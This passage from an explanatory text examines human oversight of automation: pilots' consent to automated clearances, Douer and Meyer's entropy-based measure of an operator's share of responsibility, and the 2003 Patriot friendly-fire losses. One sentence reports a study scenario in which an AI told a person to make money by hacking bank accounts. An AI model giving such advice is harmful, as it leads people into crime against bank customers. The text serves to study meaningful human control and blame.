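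Different systems may be hard to override in different ways. Olson reports from his work with Sarter that more than 75% of the problems pilots described with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control. Pilots can usually take the controls, but making a slight change to what the computer is doing requires a series of correct entries, which a busy crew may not have time to make.

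The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. This seems sensible, since answering a request for consent is itself a task. But giving up the right to approve an unimportant task risks little harm, whereas under time pressure a mistake may be as harmful as ever and the pilot no longer has time to look for it.

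A survey also can't show whether consent gives pilots the control they want from it. A pilot who must press Accept before anything happens will feel in control even if the message leaves out important information. Olson and Sarter later tested this in a simulator.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to a series of air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, meaning a reason for the pilot to refuse the clearance or stop what the automation did with it. The experimenters varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the design of the display.

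*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. Earlier researchers had not looked at the type of conflict, but the survey answers suggested that it mattered. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want.

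| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The clearance clashes with other constraints or regulations | A speed above the legal limit for that altitude |
| Goal: impossible | The clearance clashes with the aircraft's current state | "Descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation: too little | The automation does less than the pilot expects | It loads the new altitude but not the new speed |
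| Implementation: too much | The automation does more than the pilot expects | A change of runway also deletes altitude restrictions |
| Implementation: wrong manner | The automation does the task in an undesirable way | It starts the descent later than the pilot wants |

The impossible descent and the deleted restrictions come from Olson and Sarter's research, while the other three examples are hypothetical.

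The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, so they neither refused the proposed action nor intervened afterwards. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's 2001 report found that time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to detect problems with how the automation carried out a clearance. It also cites a review of research on decisions under time pressure, which found that hurried people use less information or use it more superficially, rely more heavily on the sources they consider important, and stick to one strategy. All three tendencies would favour a quick Accept, since the clearance is the most prominent information and agreeing with it is the easiest strategy.

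The experimenters compared text displays with graphic ones. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the doctoral dissertation behind this research, Olson (1999) lists conflict type, time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation as contributors to poor detection. Olson does not list display design, which suggests, but does not prove, that the choice between text and graphics made less difference than the other factors.

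Trust in controllers would hurt because a pilot who assumes a clearance is right has no reason to check it against anything. The effect of low trust in automation is more puzzling, since one would expect suspicious pilots to check more. Perhaps a pilot who thinks the automation is generally erratic has no clear idea what it should do next, so no particular oddity stands out.

According to Olson, pilots whose system loaded data-link clearances directly into the flight computer and autopilot panel knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to detect an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or in the wrong way. Some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot they presumed to be faulty, although it was following the clearance they had accepted. Typing in the altitude by hand is slow and invites errors,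 but it gives the pilot a reason to look at the number, and automatic loading removes that check.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Olson tentatively suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

### Why the extra action goes unnoticed

Olson and Sarter attribute the results to both poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot can discover a conflict by comparing the displays with what she expects, or because a display draws her attention to something she wasn't looking for. If she doesn't know what to expect and the display doesn't stand out, neither works.

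Olson describes a blind spot in how pilots monitor automated aircraft. They have moved away from a general scan of the instruments and now tend to look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. If a pilot accepts a descent and the aircraft stays level, this check exposes the problem. But if the aircraft descends and the computer also deletes something, she sees the descent she expected and looks elsewhere, so she can miss the deletion.

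A change of landing runway shows how this happens on a Boeing 757:

1. The crew have programmed a descent with altitude restrictions, which tell them how high to be at certain points on the way down.
2. A controller moves them to a different runway, and a pilot selects it in the flight management computer.
3. The computer cannot tell whether the new runway lies beside the old one or requires an approach from the opposite direction. The design assumes that the old restrictions may no longer apply, so the computer deletes them.
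4. The new runway turns out to be parallel to the old one, a short step to the side, and the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the restrictions.
5. The pilots confirm that the new runway is in the computer. They don't look for the missing restrictions, and the aircraft misses an assigned altitude.

The information was available throughout, but the flight management computer can show only a small part of its data at a time, so pilots have to realise that they need an item and remember which page it is on. In one simulator study that Olson cites from his dissertation, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike.

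The pilot who selects a parallel runway approves the new runway, but nobody asks her about the restrictions. Her case differs from that of the operator who approves a file deletion without knowing whether a backup exists, because that operator at least knows she is approving a deletion. An approval right covers only what the request describes. Everything else the computer does as a result happens under management by exception, even if the designers, the airline and the pilot all believe they are using management by consent.

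Under an approval right, someone has approved an action, but not necessarily the harmful part of it. An investigator still has to find out whether the request included that part.

### What a pilot should answer for

If a pilot has a few seconds, she can catch an impossible descent clearance by comparing the cleared altitude with her altimeter, and refuse the clearance. It is fair to criticize her for accepting it without this check, but less fair if the system loaded the clearance for her and the cockpit was busy.

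She is harder to blame for the deleted restrictions. She could have paged through the computer and found that they were missing, but she had no reason to look unless she already knew that a runway change deletes them. If her training covered this, she arguably should have known. If it did not, the people who designed the deletion and those who decided what pilots should learn made the more important choices. Olson points out that training often leaves such details for pilots to pick up on the job, because simulator time is scarce and expensive.

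A crew can also consent to an instruction that was never meant for them. Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* describes an Alaska Airlines flight on 12 September 2017 whose communications unit failed to deliver a controller's instruction to climb. Someone reset the unit before the next flight, and it then delivered the old message as a new clearance. The crew approved it, as they had been trained to, and climbed 1,000 feet. The message was wrong only because it arrived late, and equipment that checks a message's age is much better placed to catch that than a pilot is. The writer, who flew aircraft without such a monitor, recalls being sceptical of these electronic clearances at first but later accepting them "without a second thought".

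A pilot also can't protect herself by refusing as easily as the operator with the file can. She can reject a clearance, but the aircraft keeps moving, other aircraft are nearby, and the controller has to find another plan. Refusing everything she hasn't fully checked would be unsafe and would soon halt air traffic, so she can't be blamed just because she could have refused.

### Does consent keep the pilot in command?

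When 30 qualified pilots in a simulator could refuse the automation's actions, they often accepted ones they would presumably have refused had they understood them. This is strong evidence against the usual argument for management by consent, which is that pilots stay in command because nothing happens without their agreement. A pilot who agrees to an action without understanding it is formally in command but has little real control over it.

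The results fit Billings's principles fairly well. He holds that command depends on involvement, and involvement on information. Olson and Sarter's pilots were involved in the sense that they pressed the buttons, but they were not informed, so by Billings's standard they were not fully in command. An Accept button alone does not give pilots the information they need to be in command.

Olson and Sarter tested pilots only under management by consent, so their experiment does not show that management by exception would have worked better. It probably would not have, because a pilot who misses a conflict when prompted for a decision is unlikely to notice it when the automation acts on its own and nothing prompts her to look. Even careless consent prevents some mistakes, because the automation cannot act while nobody is there.

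Each of the eight descents also contained a conflict, which real descents rarely do. The experiment therefore measures how well consent works when something is wrong, not how often something is wrong. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of US regulators and the aviation industry whose members included Sarter, described commercial aviation as the safest transport system in the world, with the lowest accident rate in its history. It noted that a 1996 review by the Federal Aviation Administration had found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. It reported major improvements since then in design, training and use, and said the automated systems had contributed significantly to the safety record.

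Flying can have a very good safety record even when pilots approve automated actions without fully understanding them, because the pilot's consent is only one of several defences. Controllers monitor altitudes, and collision-warning systems monitor other aircraft. The second pilot is a weaker defence. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors, since both pilots look at the same displays and have a similar understanding of what the automation is doing. Aviation's safety record is therefore little reassurance about systems that have no controller or warning device to catch a mistaken approval.

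Pilots can also be responsible for a flight without having the power to control it, which researchers call the responsibility-authority double bind. It arises when the law makes the captain answerable for the aircraft but the automation can block the captain's inputs, as it did at Nagoya. Uninformed consent produces a milder version, in which the captain can refuse and is still answerable for the result, but does not know enough to judge when to refuse.

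### Better displays and selective consent

One reply to Olson and Sarter is that the displays are at fault, and that consent would work if pilots could see what they were agreeing to. Olson largely accepts this. He wants automation to show what it is doing and why, announce what it will do next, and use colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to important changes. He also recommends pictures over numbers when a pilot has to combine several values, and expects graphical displays of the aircraft's vertical path to help with descents.

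The 757's runway change could be fixed by showing the pilot who selects the parallel runway a message such as "Delete 3 altitude restrictions?", with the choice of keeping them. The deletion would then be part of what the pilot approves. But it is hard to know which side effects to list. A message that listed all of them would be as cluttered as the page that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened it failed to use successfully. A message that listed only the important ones would depend on the designers having foreseen which ones those are, and the designers who made the deletion automatic evidently thought they were helping.

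A more ambitious repair would have the computer infer the pilots' goals and warn them when its plan differs. Olson describes an experimental "agenda manager" that infers these goals from what pilots say and do and compares them with the automation's goals, but calls it only partially successful. The approach addresses the right problem, because a flight computer that correctly inferred that the crew meant to keep their restrictions would not need to prompt them. But it also adds a source of error, since the inference can be wrong.

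Another response is to ask for consent less often. If the automation handled minor matters under management by exception, pilots would have more time and attention for the remaining requests. The 206 pilots surveyed seem to want something similar, since they were happy to give up consent for less critical tasks. Selective consent would also help with what researchers call clumsy automation, where cockpit computers tend to reduce work when the crew have little to do and add to it during departures and arrivals, when they are already busy.

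Letting automation take minor actions without asking works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are minor. A sidestep to a parallel runway looks minor, so a designer would let it through without the crew's consent. The hardest case is an action that is both urgent and dangerous, because the survey's reasons then conflict. The action's importance calls for consent, but the lack of time makes consent worthless. Deciding earlier can help. Before the descent begins, a crew can agree which late changes they will accept, then refuse any others without analysing them at the last minute. Olson similarly recommends procedures that give crews enough time to look for mistakes while they are instructing the automation, because pilots are poor at catching errors once it is acting.

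## Operators who follow an alarm: measuring how much the human contributes

A pilot who accepts every clearance has the power to refuse, but the aircraft would fly the same route if the computer accepted the clearances by itself. The game trees for missiles and deleted files capture only an operator's power to prevent an outcome, not her actual effect on outcomes. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure that effect in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They calculate the fraction of the variation in outcomes, across many cases, that comes from the human and not from the automation. This fraction is the human's causal responsibility share.

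### Entropy and the formula

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Each side of a fair coin has probability ½, and $\log_2 ½$ is −1, so the entropy is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0 because the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

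Conditional entropy, which Douer and Meyer write $H(X/Y)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about $X$ once one knows $Y$. If $X$ is whether the street is wet and $Y$ is whether it has rained, knowing $Y$ removes most but not all of the uncertainty about $X$, since somebody may have washed a car.

Their general formula for the human's share is

$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(Z/Y_1 \ldots Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}.$$

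$Z$ is the action that the human and machine together finally carry out. $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ are the automation's measurements, $Y_a$ is its analysis of them, and $Y_s$ is the action it selects. The denominator is the total uncertainty about $Z$. The numerator is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once all the $Y$ variables are known. In the model, that remaining uncertainty can come only from the human.

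With a simple alarm and an operator who has the final word, $Z$ is just the operator's choice $X$, and the automation's part reduces to a single signal $Y$. The formula becomes

$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(X/Y)}{H(X)}.$$

The numerator equals $H(X,Y) - H(Y)$, where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair, meaning the uncertainty about signal and choice together.

### Three operators and one alarm

Suppose an alarm rings in 50 of every 100 checks on a machine, and the machine stops only if the operator presses Stop.

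Anna presses Stop whenever the alarm rings and never otherwise. Her choices have an entropy of 1 bit, but none of that entropy remains once we know whether the alarm rang, so her share is 0/1 = 0.

Ben cannot hear the alarm. He stops the machine when raw material runs low, which is unrelated to the faults the alarm detects. He stops it in 40 of the 100 checks, 20 with the alarm ringing and 20 without. Knowing whether the alarm is ringing does not help predict what he will do, so the numerator equals the denominator and his share is 1.

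Clara takes a look whenever the alarm rings and sometimes decides that it is wrong:

| | Clara stops the machine | Clara lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rings | 40 | 10 |
| Alarm is silent | 0 | 50 |

1. She stops the machine in 40 of 100 checks, so $H(X) = -(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.6\log_2 0.6) = 0.971$.
2. When the alarm rings, she stops the machine 80% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of $-(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) = 0.722$. When it is silent, she never does, which leaves 0.
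3. Each happens half the time, so $H(X/Y) = 0.5 \times 0.722 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.361$.
4. Her share is 0.361/0.971, or about 37%.

An operator who does the same thing every time, such as refusing every request or stopping the machine at every check, has no score because the formula then divides 0 by 0.

### Better alarms, smaller shares

Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon that detects objects, classifies them as targets or not, and engages the targets. In one version the operator has an approval right, and the weapon engages only if she authorises it. In the other she has a veto right, and it engages unless she aborts. Her contribution is the same in both because she has the same information and the same two choices, and the only difference is which choice requires a button press. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two arrangements is not always as substantial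 as people think.

They add that this holds only when one neglects time, which matters if the operator is sometimes absent. Suppose Clara never overrules the alarm but is at lunch for 10 of the 50 times it rings. Under an approval right, the machine keeps running in those ten cases. The table looks exactly as before, so she again scores 37%, this time because she was absent. Under a veto right, the machine would stop without her, her record would look like Anna's, and she would score 0.

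When an operator is always present, her share depends mainly on how well she and the automation can each tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as detection sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average for a non-target. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the automation is, and observes a different property of the object, such as its appearance when the automation uses its electromagnetic signature.

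In their calculations, where one object in five is a target, the operator's share falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to 0 once it is more than three times as sensitive. If the automation is less than a third as sensitive as she is, her share is close to 100%. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor. A manufacturer that improves the sensor therefore reduces the operator's share, even though her job, skill and authority have not changed.

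The operator contributes more when she and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. If the automation is three times as sensitive as she is but its threshold for calling something a target differs more than tenfold from hers, her share rises from under 10% to 40–50%, because a rational operator relies less on a system that classifies things as targets far too readily, even if it is very sensitive.

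### A control room in a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a dairy in Israel that stores milk in 30 containers. When a container runs empty, a sensor alerts the control room, and the operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. The flush happens only if he presses the button, so he has an approval right. About once a month a sensor short-circuits and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator complies, the detergent ruins the milk.

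Each container empties 4.8 times a day on average. Over a working month of 27 days, the 30 containers produce about 3,900 true alerts and one false alert, so an alert has a 0.99975 probability of being right. Operators may also remember when they last filled a container, and they estimated that they could judge its state correctly 90% of the time. They can check by walking over and climbing a ladder, which delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the alert was right. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average.

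Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks there is still milk in the container. Because the sensor is very reliable, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99775 even then. If he flushes it at once, his expected loss is 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels. If he goes to look, it is 0.99775 × 750, or about 748 shekels. A rational operator therefore flushes the container even when he believes the alert is false. His action follows the alert every time, so $H(X/Y)$ is 0 and his share is 0. Yet he is counterfactually responsible for any milk he ruins, because he could have left the button alone.

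The calculation allows only two responses, flushing and walking to the container. Douer and colleagues showed five members of staff a story in which the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the false alert and was out of the room when it came. A container usually lasts four hours, so the supervisor had much better information than a 90% guess. The supervisor said that the operator should have called him. Calling at every alert would hardly be worthwhile, since it would save only about 1.3 shekels on average (0.00025 × 5,040). But when the operator already has doubts, a call that settled the matter would be worth up to 11 shekels. The operator's share is exactly 0 partly because the model leaves out this cheap way of checking.

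The five staff members disagreed about who was to blame in a story where the dairy lost 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility, while the supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave him full responsibility or close to it. When the loss was smaller and the container had been in use for some hours, the managers and the supervisor blamed him only partly. In another story, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check, which cost the factory 750 shekels. Most of the staff approved, although by the model's calculation this was the wrong decision. Douer and colleagues call these five opinions anecdotal, but the opinions suggest that managers expect operators to question alarms even when doing so costs more than it saves.

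### Ninety students and a coloured light

The dairy calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how people behave. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether it was a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the two kinds overlapped. A coloured light suggested an answer, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

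Half of the students had an easy version of the task, in which the best strategy without the light would be right about 87% of the time, and half had a hard version, in which it would be right about 69% of the time. Every student did 100 items with a good light, which was right 87% of the time, and 100 with a poor light, which was right 69% of the time. The first 50 items were for practice.

In a second experiment, 30 other students all did the hard task. One of their lights was the good light from before. The other distinguished defective from intact items just as well, but had a very low threshold for turning red. It turned red for 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones, so a red light was correct only about half the time.

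The students' own ratings of how much they contributed ran from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Task | Light | Share the model predicts | Measured share | Students' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Hard | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Hard | Over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

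Across the six conditions, the measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted shares and 0.94 with the students' ratings. Both figures come from only six averages, and a high correlation can occur despite a large error. In both experiments, students with the hard task and the good light contributed over three times as much as the model predicted. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

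The extra contribution made performance worse. In the first experiment, these students reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the good light, while the light alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by copying it. A larger human share is therefore not a sign of better oversight, and a company that required a minimum share from its operators would lead some of them to make more mistakes.

The students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the light was than on how much they had actually contributed. Unlike the dairy's staff, they rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves. This may be because the students had used the light themselves, while most of the dairy's staff were judging somebody else's job.

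### In charge of the button and contributing nothing

An operator with an approval right can have complete formal authority and still make no difference. Douer and Meyer take an extreme case from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and, every time a light goes on, presses a button to authorise a weapon to fire. Her share is 0, as is that of a programmer who approves every command an AI coding agent proposes, provided that no command runs without a proposal.

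Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that people have a significant share only when they add something the automation lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgment. The dairy's operator would gain a share if his screen showed when someone last filled each container. But his approval would still be a formality if the sensors were so good that this information never changed his decision.

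An operator who follows an alarm may take the blame even if he contributed little to the decision. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Recent experiments suggest that the public would accept this. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case where an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did it. They considered the person more of a cause, and more to blame, than the AI. That is a reasonable judgment of someone who knowingly commits a crime, but people might judge a dairy worker who trusted a sensor differently.

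People may also excuse someone less for following a machine than for following another person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when someone followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one. The average scores were 37.8 and 35.7, a very small difference given that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 25.

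Overseers seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a system without such a choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The paper recommends telling overseers clearly what they are responsible for, partly so that others can't scapegoat them.

### What the average leaves out

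A share of 0 for the dairy's operator describes thousands of alerts, so it does not settle whether he should have flushed a particular container on a particular morning. Douer and Meyer note that their measures are averages over possible situations and do not evaluate a single past event.

Averaging also hides rare interventions that matter, because entropy depends on how often someone departs from the automation and not on what is at stake when they do. An operator who could spot the one false alert among the 3,900 each month would prevent every loss that this fault causes. But if there were as many checks without an alert as with one, his share would be about 0.2%, because he would differ from the sensor so rarely.

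The formula also credits the automation with any overlap between its decisions and the operator's. Suppose Ben stopped worrying about raw material and inspected the machine carefully, still without hearing the alarm. If he and the alarm were both nearly always right, he would stop the machine almost exactly when it rang, and his share would fall towards 0. The factory could throw the alarm away and lose nothing, yet the formula would attribute almost all of his decisions to it. This follows from the definition, since Douer and Meyer set out to measure the human's unique contribution, but it makes the share a poor guide to how much credit a careful operator deserves.

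Overlap between the operator's information and the alarm's can also mislead the operator. Douer and Meyer's worked application assumes that the human and the automation observe uncorrelated properties. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study humans who share evidence with an AI but treat its recommendation as independent, an error called correlation neglect. An operator who makes this error and reads the same faulty gauge as the alarm will feel that the alarm confirms her judgment, even though both rely on the same reading. Amin and colleagues show that the effect of AI assistance depends both on what the AI adds to the human's knowledge and on how the human distorts it, so assistance can also make decisions worse.

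### Judging one event

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) addresses the problem of averages by developing measures for single cases. It begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of equities resigned. Whether the executives deserved to go depends partly on how often such warnings were false and what the staff could have found out for themselves.

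One of the new measures is the human's share of the information behind the decision. The other is how reasonable the action was, given what the human knew. Their example has an operator who must accept signals and reject noise, where one object in five is a signal:

1. The alarm says "signal". Judging by the alarm alone, the probability of a signal is 72%.
2. The operator's own reading points strongly the other way. Judging by that alone, the probability is 1%.
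3. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to her own estimate.
4. A correct decision earns 10, accepting noise costs 10 and rejecting a signal costs 20. Rejecting is therefore worth 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 on average, and accepting is worth −8.4.
5. She rejects the object, it turns out to be a signal, and she loses 20.

To find her share of the information, Douer and Meyer measure how far the combined estimate lies from the alarm's estimate and from her own, where 0 means identical. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16. Her share is the first distance divided by the sum of both, which is 79% when calculated from the unrounded distances. The reasonableness of her decision is 1, the maximum, because she chose the option with the highest expected value. She did nothing wrong, although she supplied most of the information behind a costly mistake. These measures of her particular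 decision are a much fairer basis for a disciplinary hearing than an average, but they require knowing what she observed at the time, which investigators often cannot reconstruct.

The reasonableness measure has its own flaw, which is that its result depends on the units of value. For any action $x$ it is $e^{U(x)}/e^{U(x^*)}$, where $U$ is expected value and $x^*$ is the best available action. The dairy operator who doubted a correct alert and went to look, instead of flushing at once, gave up about 737 shekels in expected value. His decision has a reasonableness of almost exactly 0 if value is measured in shekels, but $e^{-0.737}$, or 48%, if it is measured in thousands of shekels. An investigator would have to justify the choice of units before using the number against anyone.

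Other researchers measure responsibility differently. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a causal model to compare the action someone took with an alternative, and adjusts the blame for a specific outcome according to what each party knew. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) studies agents that move around each other, and measures an agent's responsibility by how much its move narrows another's options. This measure suits automated systems that leave their operators too little time, since it assigns a machine that closes off an operator's options part of the responsibility for what she can no longer prevent.

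## Patriot air defence in 2003: approval, veto and abort in one weapon

Patriot, a US Army system of radars, computers and missile launchers, shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators have the right to approve, veto or abort an engagement, depending on how they set the system up and how far the engagement has gone. They may have only seconds to decide, and they usually can't go and look, as the dairy worker can when he doubts his sensor. During the invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003, Patriot units mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, killing three men.

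John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the operators' part in these losses. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two that destroyed the allied aircraft. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers into account when it designs equipment.

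### Two modes and an abort

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator has an approval right. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the operator has a veto right. In either mode, an operator can also abort the missile in flight. Unlike the Stop button on the file-deleting program, this abort right can prevent the whole loss, because the missile hasn't hurt anyone yet.

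Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles and crews found that automatic mode could engage them in time. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too fast and complex for a human to control each step, but he objected when the Army kept relying on automatic mode after the war. He set out his reasons in a 1992 paper that the Army published only in 2005.

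An operator who selects automatic mode approves a whole class of actions in advance. According to Hawley, the mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement. Much of what the crew can decide is therefore settled when someone selects the mode, before there is a target.

### Two versions of level 4

Sharkey has a five-level scale for weapons, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use a slightly modified version of it. At levels 1 and 2 a human chooses the targets. The other levels are:

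| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | The same | Semi-automatic mode |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto | The program selects and engages targets, and a human supervisor can override it and abort the attack | Automatic mode |
| 5 | The program attacks without human involvement | The program attacks on the basis of goals that humans set beforehand | Automatic mode, if nobody can intervene in time |

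The two modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the general ten-level scale. Sharkey's level 4 gives the human a limited time to veto an attack before it begins, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 4 also lets a supervisor stop an attack that has begun. A weapon that launched instantly but let its operator abort the missile would be at Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 4. It would be hard to place on Sharkey's scale, because the operator would still be involved despite having no veto.

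They also disagree about whether level 4 is acceptable. Sharkey rejects it because a short time to veto leaves no room for doubt and encourages people to accept whatever the computer has chosen. He gives the Patriot losses as an example. He also rejects level 3, citing an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in which operators who had the right to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require levels 1 and 2 by default, but might allow level 4, by international agreement, for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome.

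Patriot defends occupied sites, but that may not qualify it for this exception, because Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the rules to depend on where a weapon operates, including whether friendly forces are present. Many friendly aircraft flew over Iraq in 2003. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, cites a Defense Science Board report of 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong, a far worse record than the dairy sensor's.

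### The Tornado

The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry into the loss of its Tornado bomber. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the board found:

1. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Military aircraft carry an IFF system (identification friend or foe), which answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The second Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew didn't know.
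2. A US Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery. It did not have the wider picture of the airspace, and it had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that coalition aircraft used.
3. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
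4. The crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply.
5. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor killed both men in the Tornado.

It isn't certain which mode the battery was using. Hawley treats the loss as a result of relying on automatic mode, and Bertuccelli (2004), in the MIT course presentation *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, reports a belief that the shootdowns happened in that mode. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile, which sounds more like approving a launch. It also calls the battery "autonomous", meaning only that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters.

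The crew were at their screens, saw the symbol, checked the IFF and believed the computer, so the interceptor would have been launched whether they had to approve the launch or could only veto it. The mode would have mattered more if they had been away from their screens.

The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have corrected its classification of the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the crew.

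### How long a veto lasts

According to the RAF board, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, but Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The two accounts may measure from different starting points. A minute would probably have been enough to question the computer's classification, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the display and press a button.

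Bertuccelli gives rough timings for ballistic missiles. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes. Detecting the launch took about 20 seconds, identifying the target took 10 to 60, and choosing a launcher and loading the data took another 20. These steps took 50 to 100 seconds in total, which in theory left at least 80 seconds. But the interceptor also needed time to reach its target, and a crew that noticed the missile late had even less time.

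If a crew runs out of time, the incoming missile gets through when the system needs their approval to fire, and the interceptor launches when they only have a veto. Neither default is safe, so it is hard to choose one mode for the whole system. Automatic mode makes sense against a large missile attack on an army camp, but much less sense when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

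After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot stayed in automatic mode, but it could not engage anything until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. In effect, they improvised a right of approval in addition to the right of veto.

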